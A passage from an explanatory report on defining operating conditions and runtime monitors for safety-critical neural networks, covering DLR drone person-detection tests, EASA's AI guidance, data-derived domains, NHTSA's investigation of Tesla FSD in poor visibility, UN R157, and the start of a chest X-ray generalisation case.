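| 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway | the runway is between 304 and 8 pixels wide |
| Roll within 10 degrees | the runway is tilted by up to 10 degrees |
| Descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, nose 0 to 8 degrees down | the runway is at most 66 pixels below the centre and 102 above it |
| Up to 4 degrees to the side of the approach line, nose turned up to 10 degrees | the runway is up to 249 pixels left or right of the centre |

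The translation also shows conditions that the original list omits. A runway 30 m wide at 3.7 km and one 60 m wide at 7.4 km both cover 8 pixels, so the smallest size at which the network is reliable corresponds to different distances at different airports. Runway width is therefore a condition too, although it is not one of the cone's parameters. The camera's field of view is another. If the picture extended only 200 pixels to either side of the centre, the runway would fall outside it at the extreme angles even with all six parameters within range.

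The limit on one parameter can also depend on the value of another. If the drone's camera has an exposure time of two thousandths of a second, flying at 10 m/s blurs the image of the ground by one pixel at an altitude of 20 m, but by only 0.4 pixels at 50 m. At 50 m, the drone could fly at 25 m/s with the same one-pixel blur. EASA's definition allows for such dependencies. The DLR team used a single speed limit for all altitudes, which is simpler and, as far as blur is concerned, has the sole drawback of some lost availability.

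Engineers have no such formula for weather, so they have to rely on rough measures such as contrast for fog or poor light. Cappi and others also define features that a person would use to recognise a runway, such as its painted markings, and engineers can check whether these appear in a picture.

### One sub-monitor for each parameter

In the DLR system, a program called RTLola compares altitude, speed and camera angle with their limits. The monitor calculates altitude indirectly, because satellite positioning gives height above a mathematical model of the Earth, not above the ground. It subtracts the terrain height stored in a map. This worked on a flat airfield, but a city vertiport may be on a roof. If the map contained only the ground and the roof were 30 m high, the monitor would compute 40 m when the aircraft was only 10 m above the pad, and would accept pictures that it should reject.

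The monitor also checks that the aircraft stays within a tube around its planned route, and a timer checks that the aircraft reaches each waypoint in time. Torens and colleagues say monitoring the zones and the tube reduces the chance that the network is used in unforeseen surroundings.

A separate monitor checks for out-of-distribution pictures. After interviewing experts on perception, the team chose four properties, each scaled from 0 to 1:

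- *Brightness* is the average pixel value. Very low or high values suggest a wrong exposure.
- *Saturation* is the average strength of the colours, which haze reduces.
- *Entropy*, the variety of pixel values, serves as a proxy for contrast, which has no standard measure.
- *Edges* is the share of pixels where a filter finds an abrupt change in brightness. Blur lowers it.

Entropy is an imperfect proxy for contrast. A low-contrast picture has low entropy, but a picture that is half pure black and half pure white also has an entropy of only 0.125, even though its contrast is the highest possible. A sharp picture of white markings on uniform dark asphalt could therefore cause a false alarm.

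The team sets fixed limits that remove extreme pictures, and also compares each picture with the training data. Checking the properties one at a time misses unusual combinations, so the team uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how the properties vary together. Suppose brighter training pictures usually have paler colours, with a correlation of −0.8. A picture that is 1.5 standard deviations brighter and 1.5 paler than average has a distance of 1.6. A picture that is brighter and more colourful by the same amounts has a distance of 4.7, although neither value is unusual alone.

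Someone still has to choose the distance at which the monitor rejects a picture. Torens and colleagues describe this choice as a trade-off, because a stricter cut-off should improve the network's results on the remaining pictures but leaves the aircraft without a person detector more often.

A safety switch combines the two monitors and treats the network's detections as trustworthy only when both accept the picture.

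### Twelve flights with mannequins

The team tested the system in October 2022 with a six-rotor drone in place of an air taxi and mannequins in place of people. The drone flew the same route twelve times and took 6,993 pictures. It usually flew at a height of 40 m and a speed of 5 m/s, with the camera pointing straight down. In several flights, the team deliberately went outside one limit by flying at 10 m, at 80 m or at 15 m/s, or by tilting the camera 45 degrees forward or backward. Another flight went outside two limits, at 15 m and 15 m/s. For the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to blur the pictures.

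They then labelled 587 randomly chosen pictures, which contained 684 mannequins. Precision is the share of the network's detections that were correct, and recall is the share of mannequins that it found.

| Pictures | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All flights | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Within the network's limits | 0.96 | 0.87 |

The limits clearly removed pictures on which the network did badly. But the figures combine all the limits, so they do not show which ones mattered. The flights also give little evidence about where to set each limit. The planned speeds were 5 and 15 m/s, so a limit of 8 or 12 m/s would fit the results as well as 10 m/s. Similarly, no flight tested a planned altitude between 40 and 80 m, or a planned camera angle between 0 and 45 degrees.

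Even within the limits, the network missed about one mannequin in eight. It can process up to 15 pictures a second, and Torens and colleagues suggest that an aircraft could hover for a few seconds to get several chances to find each person. This helps less than it seems, because a person who is hard to see in one picture is probably hard to see in the next.

In the tape test, no picture from the taped camera had an edge value above 0.01, and no picture from the other flights had one below 0.1, so any limit between those values would have separated the two groups. Brightness, saturation and entropy were similar with and without the tape, so none of them would have revealed the fault.

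### False and late alarms

Torens and colleagues do not report how often the monitors rejected good pictures or how quickly they reacted. Their flight plots show some alarms from the route monitors. The timer ran out before the drone reached the fourth waypoint. At the ninth and last waypoint, the timer never reset because the drone did not come close enough to count as arriving. The drone then flew home, and the tube monitor correctly reported that it had left its route, though this required no action.

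For the pilot, the team designed a warning light and a counter of rejected pictures, including the number in the last 30 seconds. The light reacts at once, but the counter takes time to build up. If the lens suddenly fogged over and every picture was rejected, it would take 15 seconds for half of the pictures in that window to be rejected. If the pilot waited for that level, an aircraft descending at 1 m/s would be 15 m lower by then.

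Dario and colleagues' runway experiment gives the missing rates for similar monitors. One monitor used the same four picture properties, following the DLR work, another checked the approach cone, and a third used the network's internal signals. The network got about 20% of the 2,212 test pictures wrong. The shares below are their results divided by the number of pictures the network got wrong or right.

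| Monitor | Errors caught | Good pictures rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 23% | 20% |
| Four picture properties | 20% | 19% |
| Network's internal signals | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

The position check rejected pictures the network got wrong at almost the same rate as those it got right, so the check did little better than rejecting pictures at random. The network was wrong on about 22% of pictures outside the cone and 20% of those inside. This network does not start to fail at the cone's edges, though the cone might still be a sensible description of a landing. The DLR limits separated right answers from wrong ones much better, partly because the test flights went far beyond those limits.

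Part of the false-alarm problem comes from the choice of cut-off. As an example, Dario and colleagues suggest cutting off the most extreme 1% of training values for each property. Applying that cut-off at both ends of all four properties would reject at most 8% of the training pictures. The monitor rejected 19% of the test pictures, which showed 79 runways that were not in the training data. The four properties may have picked up new airports as well as real problems.

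The property monitor responded strongly to artificial fog, which the position check could not detect. In the heaviest fog it caught 96% of the network's errors, but it also rejected 94% of the pictures that the network got right. It detected the fog but not whether the network could handle it. With frosted-glass blur at the medium setting, the monitor caught only 16% of errors. A designer should therefore not assume that the edge check that worked for three layers of tape would work for a thin film of dirt.

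### What EASA asks for

Torens and colleagues quote the objectives in EASA's guidance that concern operating conditions.

| Objective | What the applicant must do | In the DLR project |
|---|---|---|
| CO-04 | describe the planned operation and the system's operational domain | daylight and good weather at one airfield |
| DA-03 | define the component's parameters and trace them to the system's where applicable | altitude, speed, camera angle and place |
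| DA-02 | write requirements for the component, including monitoring of its domain and detection of out-of-distribution data | beyond the scope of the project |
| EXP-05 | enable the system to monitor that inputs stay within the specified range and distribution | both input monitors |
| EXP-06, EXP-07 | enable the system to monitor its outputs and the component's confidence | not part of the tests |
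| EXP-09 | record the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards | pictures from all flights |
| EXP-19 | tell the user about unsafe conditions in time to act | warning light and counter |

EXP-05 covers the component's domain. For the aircraft's wider domain, the team relied on another part of the guidance, which asks applicants to add a layer of protection if the other measures leave too much risk. The team concluded that its system needed to monitor both domains.

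The guidance also expects a way to deactivate the AI component and a recovery system that takes over. In the DLR design, control passes to a human pilot. Torens and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether the system may use the component again after a recovery. If reuse is not allowed, a brief gust that tilts the camera beyond 10 degrees could switch off person detection for the rest of the flight. If reuse is allowed, an aircraft flying close to a limit could keep switching between the component and the recovery system, which designers would have to prevent.

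Under EASA's classification, the DLR system is at Level 1, which covers AI that assists people, because a pilot looks at the picture and decides. Torens and colleagues note that the level depends on the design, since the same network could instead abort a landing by itself, with or without letting the pilot override it.

### Where the European rules stand

The 2024 guidance covers Level 1 and Level 2, in which people and AI cooperate. In June 2026, EASA released a proposed third issue that adds Level 3, or advanced automation, in which a person may be remote or absent. Level 3 would be relevant to an air taxi without a pilot. EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August and described the proposal as the last concept paper planned under its AI roadmap.

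EASA began turning the guidance into rules in November 2025 with a proposal, NPA 2025-07. It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, linked to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. The consultation period was three months, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2026) reports that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to bring the general framework into the rules for each area of aviation.

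In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still described the specifications and the third issue as proposals. The paper's list of recent work omits the second proposal. Applicants can therefore use the objectives for now as a guide to what EASA will probably ask for, but the wording may change.

The guidance does not explain how to make a good list. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) says that EASA gives developers no further help in defining these domains, and offers its own framework.

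### Kinds of data inside and outside the domain

A list of ranges does not distinguish between points within those ranges. In 2023, Kaakai, Adibhatla and others published a framework that describes an aeronautical component's domain by the data it may receive. Torens and colleagues list the framework's data categories as nominal, edge-case, corner-case, outlier, inlier and novelty.

The framework's example is an aircraft's flight envelope, the combinations of speed and altitude at which it can fly. For illustration, an aircraft might fly at up to 250 m/s and 11,000 m, and stall below 60 m/s at sea level. Thinner air raises its stall speed to about 110 m/s at 11,000 m. A domain with separate ranges of 60 to 250 m/s and 0 to 11,000 m would include points where the aircraft stalls.

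| Kind of data | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | well inside the domain | 180 m/s at 5,000 m |
| Edge case | one parameter at its limit | 180 m/s at 11,000 m |
| Corner case | several parameters at their limits | 250 m/s at 11,000 m |
| Outlier | outside the domain | 80 m/s at 11,000 m |
| Inlier | inside the domain but wrong | a blocked sensor reports 180 m/s when the true speed is 120 m/s |
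| Novelty | of a kind the designers did not consider | ice on the wings raises the stall speed |

The categories are useful because they call for different work. Designers can collect training and test data for nominal points, edges and corners. A range check catches outliers if it accounts for the dependencies. An inlier passes every range check, so finding one requires a second sensor or a comparison with earlier readings. A novelty may also pass every check, and it usually means the list lacks a parameter.

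### Deriving the domain from recorded data

*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, also from the German Aerospace Center, describes a method that builds the domain from recorded operating points instead of from ranges given by experts.

Each recorded point *xᵢ* contributes an affinity, a bell-shaped score that is 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. With one parameter and a width of *σᵢ*, the affinity is

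*αᵢ(x) = exp(−(x − xᵢ)² / (2σᵢ²))*.

The method combines the affinities of all *N* points as

*α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) · (1 − α₂(x)) · … · (1 − α_N(x))*.

A new condition *x* belongs to the domain if its combined score, *α(x)*, reaches a threshold. The score stays between 0 and 1, and several points moderately close to *x* can together raise it above the threshold.

The method sets the width of each bell from the data. Its unit of length is the median distance from a point to its nearest neighbour. Points with close neighbours get wide bells, which bridge the small gaps between them, and isolated points get narrow ones.

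Suppose a drone has recorded good pictures at 20, 25, 30 and 45 m. The median distance between neighbouring points is 5 m. The method's standard settings give the first three points a width of 3.6 m and the isolated point at 45 m a width of 1.3 m. A threshold of 0.5 gives the following results.

| Altitude | Combined affinity | In the derived domain? | In the range from 20 to 45 m? |
|---|---|---|---|
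| 27 m | 0.96 | yes | yes |
| 33 m | 0.73 | yes | yes |
| 37.5 m | 0.11 | no | yes |
| 48 m | 0.07 | no | no |

A simple range includes 37.5 m, although nobody has flown near that altitude. With several parameters, the equivalent is the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the points. It can include combinations that are unsafe or impossible.

To set the threshold, the designer sets aside some recorded points and decides what share of valid conditions the monitor may wrongly exclude. With 99 such points and a limit of 10%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest affinity. A new valid point then has at most a 10% chance of falling below it, if it comes from the same kind of operation as the points set aside. This guarantee limits false alarms but not how many unsafe conditions the monitor accepts.

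If the records include points known to be outside the domain, the method narrows the most influential bells until the affinity at each of those points is below a chosen limit. It guarantees nothing about unsafe areas with no recorded points.

### How well the derived domains matched

The researchers first used artificial domains whose true shape they knew. They measured the overlap between the derived and true domains by dividing the area that both cover by the area that at least one covers. Each test used 1,000 points and a threshold of 0.5.

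| True shape | Overlap, derived domain | Overlap, convex hull |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate discs | 0.855 | 0.488 |
| Banana | 0.775 | 0.338 |
| Ring | 0.892 | 0.898 |

The convex hull does well on the ring because the hole is only about 6% of the disc, but it accepts every point in the hole. Most of the derived domain's errors were close to the true boundary. Some standard statistical methods for describing where data lie were slightly better at ranking points, so the researchers do not claim the best accuracy. They emphasise that their method gives the same result whatever the order of the data, which helps reviewers reproduce it.

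The method had more difficulty with five parameters. At a threshold of 0.5, the derived domain included 86% of the test points outside the true domain. Calibrating the threshold largely solved this. In tests on three shapes, including the five-parameter one, the calibrated method excluded between 93.6% and 99.8% of outside points. A fixed threshold that looks reasonable with two parameters can therefore accept most outside points with five.

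The aviation tests used two collision-avoidance networks from the same family of systems as ACAS Xu. One advises on vertical manoeuvres and the other on horizontal ones. The researchers had 622,110 recorded states for the vertical network and 385,925 for the horizontal one, and compared the derived domains with ranges known from earlier work. At every threshold, more than 99% of the points that the derived domains accepted were inside the known ranges.

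However, the derived domains were much smaller than the known ones. With 10% false exclusions allowed, they contained 59% of the points sampled in the known vertical domain and 46% of those in the horizontal one. The recorded flights had not visited the rest. The 10% applies only to flights like the recorded ones, so a drone that began flying in other conditions would trigger far more alarms.

In another test, the researchers removed the records of a dangerous region, where the other aircraft was within 300 feet vertically and at most eight seconds from its closest approach. The convex hull of the remaining points still accepted 55% of the test points in that region. The derived domain accepted 4.2%, which fell to 0.55% when the researchers added the region's points as examples of points outside the domain.

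### What recorded data cannot supply

The most serious limit of this approach is that it uses only the parameters somebody recorded. In the DLR tests, the eighth and twelfth flights were both at 40 m and 5 m/s with the camera pointing down, but the twelfth had tape over the lens. If the flight log contained only altitude, speed, angle and position, the two flights would look the same. The method also merges records that are closer together than the resolution of the instruments, so the blurred flight could be merged with the clear one. More flights would not help, because the log would still not record the condition of the lens.

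The derived domain also shows where people have operated, which may differ from where it is safe to operate. If pilots regularly flew too fast and nothing happened, the domain would include those high speeds. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* acknowledges this and describes the result as one piece of evidence in a wider safety argument, meant to support expert work. The researchers did not test what happens when operation changes after development or when someone labels the data wrongly.

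Experts can name snow, ice or a rooftop vertiport before anyone has flown in those conditions. But they overlook causes they have not experienced, such as the shadow that disturbed TaxiNet. They also tend to give each parameter its own range, because combinations are hard to imagine, and the limits they set may be habits or round numbers. Experts are better at choosing the parameters, while recorded data are more useful for checking limits and finding gaps between parameters. It therefore makes sense for experts to write a long list of parameters first, then to record as many of them as possible and use the data to correct the ranges.

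### Checking whether a list is complete

Nobody can prove that a list of conditions is complete, but reviewers can look for omissions in several ways.

1. *Trace the parameters in both directions.* Every condition on the aircraft should lead to a range for the network, a proxy or a stated reason for leaving it out. In the DLR project, daylight and good weather lead only to the four picture properties, so a reviewer should ask which kinds of bad weather those properties fail to detect.
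2. *Search the aircraft's domain for states that no component covers.* This would reveal the last 20 m of the landing.
3. *Count the data in each part of the domain.* If reviewers divided the DLR ranges into bands, they would find planned test flights at 20 to 40 m and 5 m/s but none close to 50 m or 10 m/s. For those parts, the limits rest on judgement alone.
4. *Break one condition at a time and measure the effect.* If the network does equally well outside a limit, as it nearly did outside the runway cone, the limit mostly produces false alarms.
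5. *Examine the failures that remain inside the domain.* The mannequins that the network missed within its limits are the best evidence of a missing parameter. If most of them lay in shadow, for example, the angle of the sun would belong on the list.
6. *Compare the expert's domain with one derived from data.* Where only the expert's domain includes a condition, the team needs test flights. Where only the derived one does, someone should find out whether those flights were safe.

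Several of these checks depend on what the aircraft records. EASA's objective EXP-09 calls for recording the data needed to explain a system's behaviour afterwards, which should include signals that no monitor uses yet. If a cheap sensor had measured dirt on the lens during every flight, engineers could later test whether dirt explained the missed people, but they cannot take that measurement after the flights.

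## Driver assistance in glare, fog and dust: the US investigation of Tesla

The DLR team could choose its airfield and weather, but a carmaker can't control the conditions its customers drive in. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes on ordinary roads. It is a driver assistance system, so the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. FSD relies only on cameras. On 17 October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began investigating how FSD behaves when visibility is poor.

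NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury. The investigation covered an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles, which is the number equipped with FSD, not the number that had problems.

NHTSA ended this preliminary evaluation on 18 March 2026 and moved to an engineering analysis. According to Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, such a step means the agency has found enough to suggest a real and significant safety problem. NHTSA's closing summary of the evaluation and its opening summary of the analysis, both titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), give a total of nine crashes, still with one death. The estimated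 number of vehicles rose to 3,203,754, up to model year 2026, and NHTSA planned to examine six more recent incidents.

### From the driving to the monitor

In 2024, the alleged problem was that FSD's "engineering controls" had failed to react appropriately to reduced visibility. By 2026, NHTSA had narrowed this to the degradation detection system, the runtime monitor that should recognise when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver. Tesla introduced this monitor in mid-2021, when it began replacing a combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone.

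In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the monitor failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes of the same type, and in each, FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

| Statement | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Nine FSD crashes in reduced visibility, one of them fatal | crash reports, media reports and Tesla | on record |
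| The monitor missed the condition or warned too late in the crashes reviewed | NHTSA | preliminary finding |
| The monitor has a safety defect | NHTSA's allegation | not established |
| An updated monitor might have affected three of the nine crashes | Tesla's own analysis | NHTSA is still evaluating the update |
| A new way of using camera data eliminates the degradation caused by glare | Tesla, on an earnings call in April 2025 | NHTSA has asked for the tests |

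Tesla began developing the updated monitor on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. By Tesla's own estimate, the update would have made no difference in six of the nine crashes.

In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 detailed requests, with answers due by 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on driver engagement and false alarms. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), published in October, says the investigation was still under way. Outsiders can check little of the evidence. When Land Line looked at the case page, nearly all of its 55 documents were either fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests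 for redaction.

### Counting failures that the monitor did not notice

Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labels prevented it from identifying all the relevant crashes uniformly. NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. Designers who rely on recorded data have a similar problem. If engineers find low-visibility crashes by searching for the monitor's own alerts, they will miss those in which the monitor detected nothing.

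The wording of the investigation seems to allow for this. The relevant crashes in NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) included those where the car detected reduced visibility or a consumer alleged it. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) added crashes where somebody identified the condition afterwards. The agency also required FSD to have been engaged within 15 seconds before the crash, instead of 30.

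The nine crashes can't be turned into a crash rate without knowing how far the cars had driven under FSD in glare, fog and dust. In 2026 NHTSA requested monthly mileage for each driving mode and vehicle model, but those figures would not separate miles driven in clear conditions from miles driven in poor visibility. The case is therefore better evidence of how the monitor can fail than of how often it does.

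### A condition without a sensor of its own

No sensor in the car measures visibility directly, as a wheel sensor measures speed, so the car has to infer it from camera images that poor visibility has degraded. If fog hides a stopped lorry, the image may look much like one of an empty road under a pale sky. The network may then miss the lorry and output a clear path with high confidence, so its confidence is a poor warning signal.

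NHTSA defines reduced visibility as circumstances that the vehicle "cannot clear" and that keep the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. General rain and darkness may not count, because wipers and headlights can deal with them, and a camera can compensate for some light sources by changing its exposure. The definition depends on what the network can do, so a software update can change which conditions count, as retraining did for TaxiNet. NHTSA asks whether Tesla adjusted the monitor's cut-off points after changing how FSD uses camera data.

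To set limits in advance, a designer needs the relation between the condition and the network's performance. Most of the public evidence in this case lacks that relation, and NHTSA's requests in 2026 amount to a good list of what would supply it:

- the greatest distance at which the system detects an object, and the greatest at which it classifies one, in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare;
- the conditions the system recognises while it keeps driving, those in which it hands control back, and those it cannot recognise at all;
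- the number of fog, glare and dust examples in the monitor's training and test data;
- the monitor's correct alarms, false alarms and misses, and its cut-off point.

The questions about training data imply that the monitor is itself learned, so the signals it uses may be no easier to list than those FSD uses. Its developers would still have to decide which conditions to collect examples of, and the monitor might work well in thick fog but fail in a brown dust cloud at sunset.

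### Estimating visibility from the picture

In fog, the contrast between an object and its background falls with distance. A standard approximation is

*C = C₀ · e^(−βd)*,

where *C₀* is the contrast without fog, *d* the distance and *β* a measure of how thick the fog is. Meteorologists commonly define visibility *V* as the distance at which contrast has fallen to 5%, which makes *β* about 3/*V*.

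A camera can estimate *β* from two similar objects at known distances. For example, if it sees lane markings 20 m and 40 m ahead, and the farther one has 55% of the nearer one's contrast, the fog must account for the difference because the paint and asphalt are the same. So *e^(−20β)* = 0.55, which gives a *β* of 0.03 per metre and a visibility of about 100 m.

The method fails if the road has no markings or dust has covered them, and worn paint farther ahead would look like fog. It also measures only the air between the two markings. A dust cloud that begins 80 m ahead leaves both markings sharp, so the estimate would indicate clear air until the car was almost inside the cloud.

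Measures of this type have had mixed results in aviation. They detected the tape over the DLR team's lens and heavy artificial fog in the runway pictures, but they did not show whether the network could cope with the fog. Neither result is much evidence of how they would perform in a car, where the background changes constantly.

To detect glare, a monitor can measure how much of the road region is covered by pixels at their maximum value, which carry no detail. A second proxy is the angle between the sun and the car's heading, which can be calculated without the image, like the similar signal for TaxiNet's shadow. A monitor using this angle can give a warning before the car turns a corner into a low sun, but it would raise needless alarms when clouds or a tall building block the sun, and would miss sunlight reflected from a wet road.

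Tesla tries to deal with glare by improving the input. It calls the method "direct photon counting" and claims that this eliminates the degradation. The name suggests that the network uses raw measurements of light instead of images already processed by software. That could recover detail lost in processing, but not detail from a pixel that had already reached its maximum. It would help less in fog or dust, where much of the light from a distant vehicle never reaches the camera.

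### Disagreement with another sensor

A second sensor can reveal that a camera is blinded if the two fail for different reasons. Fog and dust that hide a vehicle from a camera affect radar much less. If the radar reports an object 80 m ahead and the camera reports an empty lane, at least one of them is wrong, and the car can slow down while it determines which.

Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, on why Tesla turned radar off. Musk argued that the cameras had become so good that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio, meaning it added more error than information. This is a reasonable concern when software merges both sensors into one estimate for steering. It is a weaker argument against using radar only to check the cameras, because the radar could then trigger a slowdown without changing the estimate.

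This kind of check has weaknesses. Radar can produce false reflections, and many automotive systems filter out stationary objects so that the car doesn't brake for signs and bridges, which could also remove a stopped vehicle. On an empty foggy road neither sensor detects anything, so the two disagree only once a hazard is in range, which leaves the driver little time.

Tesla has given NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers it particularly relevant to changes in the monitor and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras, and has requested the tests and messages behind it. Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”*, a Romanian news article, points out that the contents are not public and that the title may be literal, ironic or about one narrow technical scenario. The public record therefore doesn't show whether radar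 would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

### Weather data as background

Weather reports alone are too coarse to serve as the monitor. A fog bank or dust cloud may cover a few hundred metres of road, while the nearest weather station may be many kilometres away. The public case documents contain no evidence on how well weather data would have predicted the crashes.

Weather data could still make another monitor more useful. Suppose a camera-based monitor raises an alarm in 90% of minutes with degraded vision and in 5% of clear ones, and that vision is degraded in one minute out of a thousand. Only about 2% of its alarms are then correct, and the driver gets about three false alarms an hour. If a weather service's report of nearby fog raises the chance of degraded vision to one in five, about 82% of the alarms are correct. The designer could therefore use a sensitive cut-off when fog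 is likely and a stricter one in dry, clear weather. The monitor would then be most likely to miss a sudden cloud of dust from a field, because no forecast would include it.

### Slowing down

Lower speed reduces the distance at which the car has to detect an obstacle, as in the braking example. The car needs only a rough estimate of how far it can see, whether the cause is fog, dust or smoke.

Suppose a detector works until an object's contrast has fallen to 10% of its normal value. By the formula above, its range is about 77% of the visibility. The following table gives the highest speeds from which the car can stop within that range on a wet road with a deceleration of 5 m/s². In the third column, the car brakes by itself after half a second, and in the fourth, it only warns the driver, who brakes three seconds later.

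| Visibility | Detector range | Car brakes itself | Car warns, driver brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 154 m | 132 km/h | 97 km/h |
| 100 m | 77 m | 91 km/h | 59 km/h |
| 50 m | 38 m | 62 km/h | 35 km/h |

A system that depends on a human response must slow down much earlier than one that brakes by itself. The table is accurate only if the assumed 10% is. A designer would have to measure that value for the actual network, which is why the detection distances that NHTSA requested matter.

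Needless slowing is also dangerous, since a car that drops to 59 km/h on a clear motorway may be hit from behind. NHTSA has asked Tesla about every change since April 2023 that aimed to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the needless braking that goes with them. It wants to know whether reducing false detections also made the system miss poor visibility more often.

### The driver as the last monitor

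In driver assistance, the driver is partly responsible for noticing when the system leaves its operational design domain. Under UN rules for such systems, published in the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, the systems support but do not replace the driver, who must supervise both the system and the surroundings.

NHTSA suspected in 2024 that drivers in the crashes might not have known that choosing the operational design domain was their responsibility. A driver can usually see fog but not how it affects the network. The camera may lose the vehicle ahead while the driver can still see it, or the sun may blind the camera at an angle that hardly bothers the driver. Without an alert, the driver can judge only by the car's behaviour, and a car that has failed to detect an obstacle drives just as it would on a clear road.

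Tesla's public statements made the driver's task harder to understand. NHTSA lists a post in which Tesla claimed that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". It also lists Musk's claim that FSD "can operate in all conditions", which he wrote in reply to someone who had said that it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. The agency asks Tesla whether these statements match what the system can do. In its manuals, Tesla instructs drivers to stay attentive and keep their hands on the wheel. Topka (2025), the director of NHTSA's defects office, warned Tesla by email that a planned feature might encourage drowsy drivers to use FSD.

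An alert has to arrive early enough to help. NHTSA has asked Tesla how much time passes between an obscured area coming into view, the system recognising it, the system deciding what to do, the driver getting an alert, and FSD disengaging. A designer can add up these intervals and compare the total with the time available.

Suppose a car is travelling at 108 km/h on a dry road towards a dust cloud with a stopped vehicle inside. The cloud comes into view when the car is 200 m from the vehicle. Braking at 8 m/s² takes 56 m, which leaves 144 m, or 4.8 seconds. If the driver takes three seconds to respond, the monitor has 1.8 seconds to recognise the cloud and sound the alert. If the monitor takes one second longer, the car hits the vehicle at about 79 km/h. An alert that sounds immediately before the crash, as in some of the cases NHTSA reviewed, leaves the driver no time to avoid it.

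The alert must also get the driver's attention. According to NHTSA, a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. The agency has asked Tesla for its reasons and for any tests of the effect on drivers. Tesla may have wanted to make frequent warnings less annoying, but a quieter alert is less likely to reach a driver who has stopped watching. Digital Trends reports that a driver hit a parked patrol car in California in October 2026 and reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility played a part.

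### What type approval asks for

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can investigate after problems appear. Many other countries use type approval, in which an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. UN Regulation No. 157 sets type-approval rules for automated lane keeping. It has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to UN treaty records. It covers systems that drive within a lane while the driver does something else, so the car itself has to detect when it reaches the limits of its domain.

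The manufacturer must declare how far ahead the vehicle can detect. The original version, which applied up to 60 km/h, set a minimum of 46 m. The braking formula gives the same distance for a half-second reaction and a deceleration of 3.7 m/s². The system must also have strategies to detect conditions that reduce the detection range and to compensate for them, for example by refusing to switch on, returning control to the driver or slowing down. The manufacturer must describe these strategies, and assessors examine them.

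Regulation No. 157 therefore treats poor visibility as a reduction in detection range. It doesn't specify which signals the manufacturer should use, or whether a contrast estimate or a second sensor, for example, is enough. According to the text on Lexploria, a legal database, the manufacturer has to show that the system responds safely, particularly in conditions that the physical tests don't cover. For a rare condition such as a dust storm, much of the assurance may therefore come from the manufacturer's own analysis.

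The handover rules make early detection even more important. When the system asks the driver to take over, it must normally keep driving for at least ten seconds before it begins its own emergency stop. At 60 km/h the car covers 167 m in that time, more than three times the minimum detection range. If fog cuts the range to 30 m, the car must slow down at once to a speed that fits that range, rather than hold its speed while it waits for the driver. The fallback therefore has to work in the same conditions that triggered it.

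The 2022 amendments described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added provisions on lane changes and data collection. At 130 km/h and the same deceleration, the formula requires a range of about 194 m, so fog that a slow traffic-jam system could handle would rule out driving at the top speed.

The UN rules of June 2026 cover automated driving more broadly. One is a type-approval regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as No. 185, for passenger cars, buses and goods vehicles, among others. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports another, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, for countries that bring such rules into their own national standards.

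CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* quotes a UN official who expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027. Manufacturers will have to provide evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk, submit to audits of how they manage safety, record safety-relevant data and monitor performance continuously once vehicles are on the road. This monitoring could reveal conditions that the original list left out, if the cars record enough about the light, the air and the state of their cameras for engineers to find them.

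## Chest X-ray models that relied on where the image was taken

Researchers in medical imaging have found neural networks that depended on conditions nobody had listed. The best-known case is described in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays, then tested them on images from hospitals that had supplied no training data.

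The researchers used 158,323 images: 112,120 from the clinical center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from a patient care network in Indiana. They measured accuracy as AUC, the chance that a network ranks a randomly chosen image with pneumonia above a randomly chosen image without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Trained on | AUC on new images from the same source | AUC elsewhere |
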